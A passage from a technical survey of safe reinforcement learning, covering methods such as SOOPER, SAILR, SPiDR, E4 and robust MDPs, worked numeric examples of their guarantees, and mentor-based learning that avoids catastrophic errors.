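Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 6. If the discounted forecast is 3, the total is 9 and the agent continues. If the forecast is 5, the total is 11, which is over budget, so the prior policy takes over. A proposed action that passes this test leaves enough of the budget for the prior policy to finish the episode. The agent can therefore use the part of the budget that the prior policy would leave unused, and visit places that policy would avoid.

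### SOOPER: learning in simulation

The agent trains its own policy inside the learned model, as Dyna-SAuR does with its filter. A simulated episode ends as soon as the agent proposes an action that would trigger a handover in the real environment. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the total reward the prior policy would collect from that point on.

For example, the prior policy might earn at least 40 more points from some state. Training teaches the agent to avoid the handover if it could earn 60 by staying in control, but handing over is better if it could earn only 30. Earlier methods that end episodes early leave this final reward to the designer, but SOOPER calculates it from the model. The training problem has no separate constraint, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can solve it.

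An agent that only maximised its predicted reward might never collect the data it needs to show that a better policy is safe. SOOPER therefore gives it a bonus for visiting uncertain states during simulated training. Each step earns

$$\tilde r(s,a) + (\lambda_{\text{explore}} + \lambda_{\text{expand}})\,\lVert\sigma_n(s,a)\rVert$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward including the final payment. One weight encourages the agent to look for higher rewards, and the other encourages it to widen the set of policies that it can show to be safe. SOOPER thus adds the same uncertainty to the reward when the agent plans and to the cost when it checks an action. The agent seeks out unfamiliar states, but only where it can still afford to return to the prior policy.

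### What the two theorems guarantee

SOOPER has two theorems, which rely on the following assumptions:

- The next state is a fixed, unknown function of the state and action, plus independent Gaussian noise with a mean of zero and constant variance.
- This function, the reward and the cost are Lipschitz with known constants, and reward and cost are never negative and have known upper limits.
- The unknown function has a norm below a known bound, relative to a bounded kernel.
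- The prior policy keeps the expected cost within the budget under every model that is plausible at the start. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its expected future cost is also no higher than the best permitted policy's from any state. It chooses its actions with some Gaussian randomness.
- With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true dynamics are among the plausible models in every episode.
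- The best permitted policy keeps its expected cost strictly below the budget, though possibly only just, and has some minimum amount of randomness.

By the first theorem, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that the expected cost is within the budget in every episode of the training run. As with other limits on average cost, the actual cost of a single episode can still exceed the budget. If $\delta$ is 0.05, there may be a 5 per cent chance that the plausible models exclude the true one, and the agent could then exceed its budget in many episodes.

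The second theorem limits the regret over $N$ episodes, compared with the best policy within the budget:

$$R(N) \le \mathcal{O}\left(\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\,\sqrt{N}\right)$$

The *information gain* $\Gamma$ measures how much the agent could still learn about the dynamics from that many observations. If $\Gamma$ hardly grows, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. But if $\Gamma$ grows as fast as $N^{1/7}$, the bound grows at least as fast as $N$ and no longer shows that the agent improves. The theorem is therefore most useful for smooth dynamics, where the agent can learn a lot about other situations from each observation.

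### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

The researchers first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a race car and robots from Safety Gym. They trained the prior policies with incorrect dynamics, then let the agents continue training with the correct ones. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, it earned at least about as much reward as the best other method that also stayed within the budget. The comparison included two standard methods for constrained problems, which started from the same prior policies.

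These results are averages over 128 runs of each policy, so a rare disaster might not be noticeable in them. A single run with a cost of 1,000 would add less than 8 to the average.

In another test, the prior policy came from 2 million recorded transitions of Safety Gym's Point robot. The agent then improved on this policy within the budget and outperformed the other methods. The reported costs cover only the later training, not any harm done while collecting the data. SOOPER also handled a task in which the agent saw only small greyscale images, after its image-processing network had trained on a version of the task with different dynamics.

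The most demanding test used a real remote-controlled car that received 60 commands per second. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, despite delays in its steering and position tracking. The prior policy came from a physics-based simulator. Over five repetitions, the reward roughly doubled while the measured cost stayed within the constraint. The method can therefore work outside a simulator, but five runs provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if all five were safe, the true failure rate could be as high as 45 per cent per run.

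### Other ways to use a safe policy

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, had already combined a backup policy with training episodes that end when the backup policy takes over. Their algorithm, SAILR, blocks an action if its estimated risk exceeds the risk of following the backup policy by more than a threshold $\eta$.

A safety critic with a fixed threshold of 10 per cent would block every action in a state where even the backup policy fails 30 per cent of the time. With $\eta = 0.02$, SAILR would allow an action with a risk of 31 per cent there, because handing over to the backup policy would lower the risk by only one percentage point. The backup policy therefore has to be safe only from the starting states.

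The final policy runs without the backup. Its probability of failure is at most

$$q + \frac{\eta + e}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon$$

where $q$ is the backup policy's estimated risk from the start, $e$ is the most by which the estimates understate the risk from one step to the next, and $\varepsilon$ is how far training falls short of the optimum. Small errors matter a great deal in this bound. With a discount rate of 0.99, an $e$ of only 0.001 adds 10 percentage points.

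In simulated robot tasks, SAILR caused far fewer violations during training than standard methods. But the reward it can lose depends on the probability that the best policy would trigger the backup. If this probability is 0.1 and the discount rate is 0.99, the bound allows a loss of 20 out of a maximum return of 100. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* argues that SAILR has no conditions ensuring that this probability falls over time. SOOPER's forecasts become less pessimistic as its model improves, so a good policy triggers the backup less often.

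*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2025) separates exploration from the task. In the first stage, the agent ignores the reward and chooses the policies it is least certain about among those that stay within budget under every plausible model. In the second stage, it maximises the reward over the set of safe policies, which exploration has enlarged. Under assumptions similar to SOOPER's, the agent is safe in every episode with high probability and eventually finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach. Its rewards may be very low during the first stage, whereas SOOPER pursues the task from the start.

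On two simple control tasks, ActSafe violated no constraints during ten episodes of exploration. A version that used only its average model and ignored the uncertainty did violate them, although it ended with a higher reward. For tasks with camera images, ActSafe uses neural networks, which contain no information about the environment before training, so As and colleagues first collected 200,000 steps of data without enforcing safety. ActSafe then caused far fewer violations than the other methods, but this result does not show that an agent can be safe from its first step.

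*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) replaces the worst-case calculation with a set of randomly drawn models. Its algorithm, SBSRL, accepts a policy only if its expected cost is below the budget by some margin in every model. If the set is large enough, at least one model is probably close to the real environment.

The theory can require an enormous number of models. Suppose the state has four dimensions, the norm bound is 2, and a random draw has a 5 per cent chance of staying within the required distance of the prior model in each dimension. To be 95 per cent sure of including a good enough model, the agent would need about 1.4 billion models. The researchers found that far fewer were enough in practice.

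To encourage exploration, SBSRL requires each policy to visit states whose uncertainty adds up to at least a set amount, rather than adding a bonus to the reward. If the most rewarding policy already meets this requirement, the agent follows it. Exploration stops once no safe policy meets it. SBSRL stayed within its limits in tests on a simulated pendulum, a simulated cart with a pole and a real race car. A version that checked only the average prediction exceeded the limits in both simulated tasks and caused more harm in the car tests, which used three seeds.

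SBSRL's second theorem guarantees a nearly optimal policy only among those that the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. For example, a robot might be safe when it walks slowly or runs fast, but stumble at every speed in between. Gradual exploration would then never reach the run, even if running would yield much more reward.

### Zero violations with finitely many states

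When there are finitely many states and actions, researchers can prove more precisely how prior knowledge affects harm during learning. The OptCMDP algorithm needs no prior knowledge of transitions, rewards or costs. It assumes the highest plausible reward and the lowest plausible cost, so the agent tries unfamiliar actions and is likely to exceed its cost budget at times. The total excess grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

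*AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) removed these violations by giving the agent a small model of everything that affects safety. For a robot arm that might overheat, this model could count recent movements and leave out the position of the object the arm has to reach. The agent still has to learn the rest of the environment and the reward.

A simplified version of their main example shows how this helps. A robot enters one of two rooms at random. One action costs 1 in either room but earns a reward only in the first, and the expected cost may be at most 0.1. The robot knows the cost but not how often it will enter each room. It can safely take the action 10 per cent of the time in each room. Once it learns that it enters the first room half the time, it can take the action there 20 per cent of the time and never in the second room. The expected cost is still 0.1, but the reward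 doubles.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, October 2026) extends earlier results to agents with several goals, such as speed and low energy use. It gives guarantees for three levels of knowledge. As in SOOPER, the agent is optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about costs.

If the agent knows a policy that stays strictly below every limit and knows that policy's costs, every policy it runs is safe with high probability. If it knows the policy but not the costs, it can estimate them cautiously and keep the same guarantee. If it knows neither, it must first search for such a policy, and the total violation then has an upper bound that does not depend on the number of later episodes. This bound may be acceptable when violations gradually wear down a motor, but not when a single crash can destroy the machine.

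The known policy is useful because its expected cost is below the limit. Suppose the limit is 10, the safe policy has an expected cost of 7, and a new policy's might be as high as 16. The agent can follow the safe policy two thirds of the time and the new one a third of the time, for an expected cost of at most 10. If the safe policy's expected cost were exactly 10, the agent could not try the new one without risking a violation. But in the episodes where the agent follows the new policy, the expected cost may still be 16. Like SOOPER's first theorem, these results limit expected costs.

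### What the agent has to know in advance

None of these methods needs an exact model of the whole environment, but each relies on substantial prior knowledge.

| Method | Knowledge of what actions do | Knowledge of safety | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP, CoLSafe-MDP | Where each action leads | Some safe states and how fast safety can change | Harm at every step |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | An approximate model and a bound on its errors | A policy that is safe in a small region, and a Lyapunov function | Leaving the safe region |
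| SAILR | None | Which states are unsafe, a backup policy and estimates of its risk | Probability of failure |
| ActSafe, SOOPER, SBSRL | How complex the dynamics can be | At least one policy within budget | Expected cost per episode |
| AlwaysSafe | How actions affect everything relevant to safety | The costs | Expected cost per episode |
| Li and colleagues | None | A strictly safe policy, for zero violations | Expected cost per episode or step |

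The theoretical problem is ill-posed without assumptions, according to As and colleagues, and the February 2026 analysis describes safe exploration with a completely unknown model as almost impossible. Most of the methods combine two kinds of knowledge from the earlier ranking, smoothness and a safe policy. In practice, the safe policy may already contain most of what an engineer knows about the machine.

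### When the starting knowledge is wrong

If the agent underestimates its uncertainty, it hands over to the prior policy too late. Suppose SOOPER's agent has used 6 of its cost budget of 10 and forecasts 3 more, but the true expected remaining cost is 5. It will continue because it forecasts a total of 9, but the true expected total is 11. A late handover may also leave the prior policy in a situation it cannot handle, as often happened with the recovery policies in Thananjeyan and colleagues' tests.

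This matters in practice because the theorems use carefully calibrated intervals, while the versions for complex tasks usually rely on disagreement between neural networks, which can miss errors that the networks share. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a common fast approximation of Gaussian processes also tends to underestimate uncertainty, which can invalidate a safety guarantee.

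Their remedy is to compare each predicted safety margin with the actual one. If 90 per cent of past errors were below 0.3, the robot may act only when its predicted margin is at least 0.3. The required margin grows after an unexpectedly large error. The method worked in simulations of a quadrotor and a cart with a pole. However, it relies on past errors, so the required margin may be too small when the robot first meets a new kind of surface.

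A bad starting policy is harder to correct, because the agent turns to it when its own plans look too risky. In SAILR's bound, any risk in the backup policy carries over directly to the final policy. SOOPER's theorem does not apply if its prior policy exceeds the budget. More data may reveal the problem by raising the forecast risk, but the agent then has nothing safer to switch to. A policy from a simulator is only as reliable as the assumed limit on how much the simulator differs from reality. That assumption is also the main difficulty in training for transfer.

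SOOPER, ActSafe and SBSRL also assume that each episode ends and the next begins in a fresh starting state. On a test track, for example, a person can put the car back at the start. The papers on SOOPER and SBSRL describe learning without such resets as an unsolved problem.

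## Robustness to an environment that differs from the one learned in

An agent that learned without an accident may still have one later if its environment changes or if the simulator it learned in left something out. Researchers try to prevent this by training the agent for the worst environment in a set of possible ones. Choosing this set often requires prior knowledge.

### Bad luck, wrong models and wrong observations

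"Robustness" can mean protection against bad luck, a wrong model, or corrupted observations. A choice between two actions shows how the first two meanings differ. Action A gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, while action B always gives 3. A's average reward is 4, so an agent that maximises expected return chooses A.

An agent that knows these probabilities exactly may still want to avoid the rare loss. It then needs a *risk measure*, which scores a whole distribution of outcomes with one number. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction $\lambda$ of outcomes. For the worst tenth, A scores −50. For the worst half, it scores −2, because losses make up a fifth of that half. B scores 3 in both cases.

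The agent has estimated the probability of the loss at 0.1, but the real probability $q$ may be higher. A's average is $10 - 60q$, which drops below 3 once $q$ exceeds about 0.117.

| Criterion | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average if $q$ is 0.1 | **4** | 3 |
| Average of the worst half if $q$ is 0.1 | −2 | **3** |
| Average of the worst tenth if $q$ is 0.1 | −50 | **3** |
| Lowest average if $q$ is between 0.09 and 0.11 | **3.4** | 3 |
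| Lowest average if $q$ is between 0.05 and 0.15 | 1 | **3** |

The two problems are mathematically related. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the formula

$$\text{CVaR}_\lambda(X) = \min_{P'} \big\{\, \mathbb{E}_{P'}[X] \;:\; P'(\omega) \le P(\omega)/\lambda \ \text{ for every outcome } \omega \,\big\}$$

Averaging over the worst half therefore gives the same score as letting an adversary double the probability of any outcome. In this example, an agent that ignores the best 15 per cent of outcomes already prefers B. But the formula can only reweight outcomes that have nonzero probability under $P$, so it does not protect against a loss that the agent's model leaves out.

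An agent's observations can be wrong even when the environment behaves as it did in training. A robot's sensor may report that a wall is 2 metres away when it is 1.5 metres away, so the policy acts on the wrong state even though the brakes and floor have not changed. If the designer knows that the error is at most half a metre, the robot can plan for the shortest distance consistent with the reading, which is 1.5 metres. The methods below mostly assume that the agent sees its true state.

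### Planning against a set of models

A *robust Markov decision process* has an *uncertainty set* of transition probabilities in place of a single rule. The set usually surrounds a best estimate, the *nominal model*. The value of an action is then its reward plus the value of what follows under the worst member of the set:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$$

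This is the *robust Bellman equation*. If each set $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ contains only one distribution, it becomes the ordinary Bellman equation, which Q-learning solves from experience. Adding a distribution to a set either lowers the value or leaves it unchanged.

The equation assumes that the set is *rectangular*, meaning that the adversary can pick the worst transitions for each state and action separately. Without this or a similar structure, even calculating the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves this by showing that a fast method for this calculation could also determine whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

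Another of Grand-Clément's examples, the Heaven or Hell problem with a way back, shows that a robust policy may need memory. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with no reward, and both states lead back to the start. The agent does not know which action is which.

The best policy without memory tosses a coin every time. With a discount rate of 0.9, its worst-case return is about 2.37. A policy that tosses a coin once and then remembers the result achieves 4.29. If the designer adds a third possible environment, in which both actions lead to the good state half the time, no policy can achieve more than 2.37 there. The worst-case return then drops back to 2.37, and learning no longer improves it.

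Much therefore depends on which environments the set contains. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual formulation, in which the user specifies the set's shape and size. In an unknown environment, the agent does not even have the nominal model on which the set is centred.

### Training against an adversary

Designers can train a second policy, the adversary, to disturb the agent, rather than write down the set of disturbances the agent should withstand. The adversary might push a robot or alter its actions, and it receives more reward when the agent receives less. The set then consists of everything the adversary can do.

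*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) adds a safety constraint to this game. Its example is a car merging into a busy lane, where an aggressive merge may provoke another driver to block the way and hesitation may encourage others to close the gap. A fixed set of transition probabilities does not capture these reactions well.

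The safety constraint makes the game harder to solve. The behaviour that delays the car most may not be the behaviour most likely to cause a collision, so a single adversary may not represent both worst cases. The usual Lagrangian method can therefore fail, because it relies on one combined objective. RHC-UCRL instead uses a large fixed penalty that applies only when the agent falls short of the safety requirement.

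RHC-UCRL starts without knowing the dynamics. It assumes that the dynamics are smooth, that the model's error estimates are reliable, and that the system resets after each episode. Under these assumptions, both regret and total safety violations grow more slowly than the number of episodes. The regret bound contains a factor $C^H$, where $H$ is the length of an episode. If every smoothness constant is 1, $C$ is about 6.9, and the factor for a 20-step episode is about 65 quadrillion. The theorem shows that the agent eventually improves, but the bound is too large to give a useful estimate of how soon.

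Adversarial training still relies on prior knowledge, because someone must specify which disturbances the adversary can apply. Training against sideways pushes may not prepare a robot for a slippery floor. RHC-UCRL also chooses the adversary's actions during training, which is possible in a simulator or on a test rig but not when the adversaries are real drivers.

### Randomised simulators and SPiDR

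*Domain randomisation* trains one policy in many versions of a simulator, each with randomly chosen properties such as mass or friction. It is the standard way to prepare a robot for the real world, but it usually maximises the average result over these versions rather than the worst.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) proves that a policy that is within budget in every simulator can be unsafe in reality, even if every simulator is almost right. In its example, the agent makes one choice and then stays either in a state that gives both reward and cost at every step or in one that gives neither. Suppose that in every simulator, action 1 leads to the costly state with probability 0.55 and action 2 with probability 0.50. The budget allows a probability of up to 0.55, so the agent takes action 1 for the extra reward. In reality the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.55, so only action 2 is within budget.

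Training on a wider range of simulators may not help if they all lack physics that is present in the test environment. In one experiment, As, Qu and colleagues trained a simulated race car with a simple model and tested it with one that included tyre forces and motor dynamics. The car still broke its safety limit after they widened the range of randomised throttle settings from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, because this did not add the missing physics.

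Their method, SPiDR, adds a charge to the cost wherever the simulators disagree:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a)$$

Here $v(s,a)$ is the variance of the next states that several random simulators predict, summed over all dimensions. If half the simulators predict that the car will be at 1.9 metres and half predict 2.1, the variance is 0.01, and with $\lambda = 20$ the step's cost rises by 0.2. The agent then trains on this higher cost with the original budget. SOOPER penalizes uncertainty in a similar way, but it estimates uncertainty with a model learned on the real system.

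By the safety theorem, a policy that stays within budget on the penalized cost also stays within budget in the real environment, provided the penalty is at least as large as the harm that the simulators' errors could cause. Nobody can measure that harm in advance. The variance between the simulators' predictions can be used in its place if the real dynamics are close to the average simulator, the state space is bounded, and the variance is above some minimum everywhere. The last condition excludes the most dangerous case, in which the simulators all agree but are wrong.

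SPiDR's policies stayed within the safety limit on a real race car and on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to keep its joints away from the ends of their range. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the limits in simulation but broke them by a wide margin on both machines. On the Go1, policies from RAMU, an earlier robust method, followed commands in only 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's policies completed every trial. RAMU was at a disadvantage because it had trained in a single simulator. Each policy had five trials on the car and ten on the robot.

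The designer still has to choose $\lambda$, and As, Qu and colleagues recommend starting with a high value on the real machine and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first run is safe only if the starting value is high enough, and they suggest basing that value on how accurate the simulator is.

### Sets built from data, and E4

An agent can also build the uncertainty set from its own experience. It counts how often each action led to each state and keeps every model that fits the counts well enough. The set shrinks as data accumulate, so nobody has to guess its size in advance.

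Collecting enough data may require many losses, though. Suppose an agent tries action A repeatedly and loses 50 exactly a tenth of the time. To be 95 per cent sure that the real probability is below 0.117, and that A is therefore better than B, it needs roughly 1,000 tries, including about 100 losses. This is impractical if each loss is a broken robot.

Bossens and Bishop (2022), in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E4)*, use such sets to keep the agent safe while it collects the data. Their algorithm, E4, calls a state *known* once the agent has tried every action there often enough. It then works as follows:

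1. In a known state, the agent follows a nearly optimal policy within its budget if it has one.
2. Otherwise, it heads for an unknown state.
3. In an unknown state, it takes the action it has tried least often there.
4. As soon as it might exceed the budget, an *escape policy* takes it back to the known states.

The escape policy is designed for the worst environment consistent with the data. For each state and action, a distribution $P$ over outcomes is consistent if $\lVert P - \hat P\rVert_1 \le \psi$, where $\hat P$ is the observed distribution. With $\psi = 0.1$, an adversary could move a probability of 0.05 from the best outcome to the worst.

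Bossens and Bishop prove that E4 finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time and, with high probability, keeps the expected cost within budget throughout learning. Unlike SOOPER, it does not need resets. The probability of failure is at most $UA\delta_\psi + \delta$, where $U$ is the number of unknown states, $A$ is the number of actions and $\delta_\psi$ is the chance that a given uncertainty set does not contain the true transition probabilities. With 40 unknown states and four actions, this bound is 16 per cent plus $\delta$ even if each set is 99.9 per cent reliable.

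E4 also needs prior knowledge. For an action the agent has never tried, a set based only on data contains every possible result, including Hell. E4 avoids the impossibility argument by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps on average, so no state is inescapable. It must also be given the largest possible cost of a single step, and the budget must be at least that large. These requirements assume that no single step can cause a catastrophe that costs more than the whole budget.

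The number of visits needed to make a state known is polynomial but impractically large. It grows with the fourth power of $STG/\epsilon$, where $S$ is the number of states, $T$ is the planning horizon, $G$ is the largest possible return or cost, and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. For a grid of 48 states with $T = 23$, $G = 10$ and $\epsilon = 1$, this is about $10^{16}$ visits per state before constant factors.

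### The robustness of random policies

Some robustness may come from an ordinary algorithm without any explicit set. *Maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning rewards the agent for keeping its policy random, as in the pendulum experiments with a temperature setting. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that such an agent also maximises a lower bound on its worst-case performance. Let $J(\pi; p, r)$ be the expected reward plus the entropy bonus over $T$ steps, for policy $\pi$, dynamics $p$ and reward $r$. Then

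$$\min_{\tilde p \in \tilde{\mathcal{P}}(\pi)} J(\pi; \tilde p, r) \ \ge\ \exp\big(J(\pi; p, \bar r) + \log T\big)$$

The result holds under specific conditions:

- The reward $r$ is positive for every state and action.
- The entropy of the next state is finite for every state and action. In continuous spaces, this excludes dynamics without any randomness.
- The agent trains on a more pessimistic reward than the one it should maximise, $\bar r = \frac{1}{T}\log r + \mathcal{H}[s' \mid s,a]$, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the next state.
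- The changed dynamics $\tilde p$ stay within a set $\tilde{\mathcal{P}}(\pi)$ that depends on the policy. Its size is at least the policy's total entropy over an episode.

The set limits the average change, so an adversary can alter a few transitions a lot or many transitions slightly. A larger entropy bonus makes the set larger.

The cliff grid does not meet the first of these conditions, because all its rewards are negative. Adding 101 points to every reward would make them positive, but the agent would then earn the most by never reaching the goal. The pessimistic reward also requires knowing how random the environment is in each state, unless the randomness is the same everywhere. This method therefore also depends on prior knowledge, and it gives the designer less control over the set than the other methods do. Eysenbach and Levine did not establish whether the result extends to the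 sets that most other work uses.

Their experiments suggest why randomness helps. A simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put a barrier in the way. The standard agent always took the same route and almost always hit the barrier, while the maximum-entropy agent had learned many routes and often got round it. In another task, the agent had to insert a peg into a hole that an adversarial search had moved. Both agents could handle small shifts, but only the maximum-entropy agent could handle shifts of 1.5 to 2 centimetres, and neither could handle larger ones.

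On simulated robots with changed masses, a large entropy bonus worked at least about as well as two methods that train against an adversary. Only large bonuses gave much protection against a sudden push to the puck. The need for a large bonus conflicts with safety, because Massiani and colleagues found that raising the temperature, which sets the size of the bonus, also requires higher penalties for failure. A maximum-entropy agent can reduce this conflict by acting less randomly near danger, as one did in a navigation test.

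### Learning robustly without a nominal model

Most theory on robust learning assumes that the agent already has plenty of data or can sample any action in any state, which in practice requires a simulator. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) gives the tightest bounds so far on how many samples are needed, but it still assumes that the agent can sample any action in any state.

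In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) study an agent that learns only by acting in the nominal environment, which it does not know at first. The agent has to find a policy that works well throughout a set of environments around the nominal one. They measure regret by worst-case value and prove that it grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The bound does not depend on the number of states, so the method could in principle work in large environments.

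But the agent needs to have seen the situations that matter in the worst case. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) proves that otherwise any algorithm's regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes. Suppose a delivery robot trains in a building where the floor is always dry, but its uncertainty set allows a 5 per cent chance of a wet floor, where only one of two manoeuvres is safe. As in the Heaven or Hell problem, nothing in the robot's experience shows which one is safe, however long it trains.

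Ghosh and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the worst case contains no transition that is impossible in the nominal environment. Sets based on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how much two distributions differ, meet this condition automatically. In the example with actions A and B, a KL distance as small as 0.0015 makes B the better choice. But if the nominal probability of a wet floor is zero, no KL set of any size includes an environment where the floor can be wet. The guarantee therefore covers changes in the probabilities of transitions that are possible in the nominal environment, but not new transitions.

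*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026), which studies several agents learning together, also requires training data that cover the worst case to prove that regret grows slowly.

### Robust agents that explore unsafely, and the reverse

Bossens and Bishop list safe exploration and robustness to model errors as separate requirements, and an agent can meet either without the other.

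Ghosh and colleagues' agent becomes robust, but it explores optimistically, with no limit on the harm it does while learning. RHC-UCRL has a safety constraint, but its total violations may keep growing. If they grow with the square root of the number of episodes, the average violation per episode shrinks toward zero, yet 10,000 episodes could still include 100 units of violation. SPiDR's agent can fail any number of times in the simulator without doing damage, but the method would not suit an agent that has to learn on the real machine.

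In the opposite case, an agent explores safely and then the environment changes. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* requires safety in every learning episode, but it assumes that the dynamics stay the same. The car that tested its brakes before driving closer to a wall could fail if they changed. Its tests on a dry road let it come within about 36 metres of the wall instead of 50. If rain then makes the brakes as weak as the car had originally allowed for, it hits the wall, though it would have stopped in time if it had kept to 50 metres.

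Safe exploration works by shrinking the set of plausible models, which can remove the margin that would have protected the agent if the environment changed. A designer who expects changes should therefore separate uncertainty about the present environment from the allowance for future changes. Data should reduce the uncertainty about the present, but a car's allowance for rain or worn tyres, for example, should not shrink unless the data include those conditions.

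### Whether worst-case planning is too cautious

Critics of worst-case planning object that it prepares for combinations of bad events that rarely happen. Suppose a robot has to cross ten cells and normally has a 1 per cent chance of slipping in each, but the chance might be as high as 10 per cent. Under a rectangular set, the worst case is a 10 per cent chance in all ten cells at once. The chance of crossing safely is then 35 per cent, compared with 90 per cent normally, and the robot may refuse to cross. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) acknowledges that choosing the worst case separately for every state and action can make policies overly conservative.

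One reply is to choose a better set. Grand-Clément describes a model called "Lightning Does not Strike Twice", in which the adversary can depart from the nominal model only a limited number of times. With at most two slippery cells, the worst-case chance of crossing rises to 75 per cent. The agent only has to track the number of departures so far as part of its state. But someone has to choose the limit, and a limit of two would be too low if a flood made every cell in the corridor slippery.

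Another option is an *s-rectangular* set, in which the adversary still treats each state separately but cannot tailor its choice to each action. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports that such sets limit how cautious the policies are and typically lead to better ones, for example when the set comes from data. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that the best policy may then have to be random. This could be unwelcome in a safety-critical system.

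As, Qu and colleagues reply with experiments in which SPiDR lost little performance in most tests. On the real race car, it earned more reward than domain randomisation, whose less cautious policy often overshot the target. They concede that an agent may avoid safe, rewarding places where the simulators' predictions differ. Their results show that caution can reduce performance only slightly when the simulators are fairly good, but not how much it would reduce performance with a poor simulator.

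How cautious an agent should be also depends on the stakes. If the probability of A's loss is 0.1, choosing B gives up an average of 1 point per decision. If it is 0.15, choosing B gains an average of 2. B is therefore better on average only if the designer thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the higher figure is right. For small, frequent losses, this average is a sensible guide, and a worst-case rule that ignores it wastes reward. It is a poor guide when the loss is a catastrophe, because the agent may not survive long enough for later gains to offset the loss.

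## Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent that may not survive its first serious mistake can still learn by consulting a *mentor*, a person or trusted program that can show it what to do before it acts. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent can ask a good mentor which action the mentor would take, then take the same one. Because a mentor's time is limited, the agent also has to work out when it can act without help.

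### The mentor protocol

In their paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues describe an agent that, at every step, observes the state, decides whether to ask a mentor for help, and then acts. If it asks, it learns which action the mentor would take in that state before choosing its own. Otherwise, it gets no feedback. It never observes rewards, so everything it learns about how to act comes from the mentor's answers.

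The agent aims to keep both its regret and the number of questions it asks growing more slowly than the number of steps $T$. Regret is the reward the agent loses compared with the mentor, who may be far from perfect. For this comparison, the agent and the mentor start in the same state, and each then continues from the states its own actions lead to. Because the environment never resets and some errors are permanent, an agent in Hell keeps losing reward relative to a mentor in Heaven at every later step.

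### Local generalisation

In an environment with infinitely many states, the agent can't ask about each one, so it has to apply what it learned in one state to others. *Local generalisation* is the assumption that this works for similar states:

$$\big|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\lVert s - s'\rVert$$

Here $\mu(s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in state $s$, and $\pi^m(s)$ is the action the mentor takes in $s$. Both terms are about the current state $s$. The second is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in $s$ if it copies what the mentor did in another state $s'$.

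Suppose the mentor braked 30 metres from a crossing, and the agent is now 31 metres away. If $L$ is 0.001 per metre, braking now raises the risk by at most 0.001 compared with whatever the mentor would do at 31 metres. The agent only has to measure how far its current state is from the nearest relevant state it has asked about, and does not have to know $L$. Without local generalisation, avoiding catastrophe with few questions can be impossible even if the mentor follows a simple policy.

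### From predicting the mentor to earning reward

The proof has three *reductions*, each of which uses a solution to one problem to solve a harder one. The numbers below are for a million steps in a one-dimensional environment with $L = 1$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The starting point is an algorithm that learns to predict the mentor's action when it is given the correct action after every step. Such algorithms make few mistakes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is not too complicated. In the first reduction, the agent asks the mentor for help on about 32,000 of the million steps, chosen at random, and trains the algorithm only on those answers. Because the algorithm gets an answer on only about one step in 32, the limit on its mistakes rises by a factor of about 32, and any of these mistakes could still be catastrophic.

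The second reduction adds a check for unfamiliar situations. The algorithm proposes an action, and the agent looks for the nearest stored state in which the mentor took that action. If this state is more than $\varepsilon$ away, the agent asks the mentor, does as the mentor would, and stores the current state with the answer. Otherwise it carries out the proposal. This adds no risk if the proposal matches what the mentor would do, and at most $L\varepsilon$ if it doesn't, because the mentor took the same action in a nearby state.

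With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and about 32 mistakes, the total extra risk of catastrophe over the million steps is about 0.032. For longer runs, the agent uses a smaller $\varepsilon$, and the total extra risk, not just the average per step, shrinks towards zero. In an earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues proved this for one particular algorithm. They summarized the result as showing that any class of policies that is learnable without the risk of catastrophe is also learnable with it, provided the agent can ask for help.

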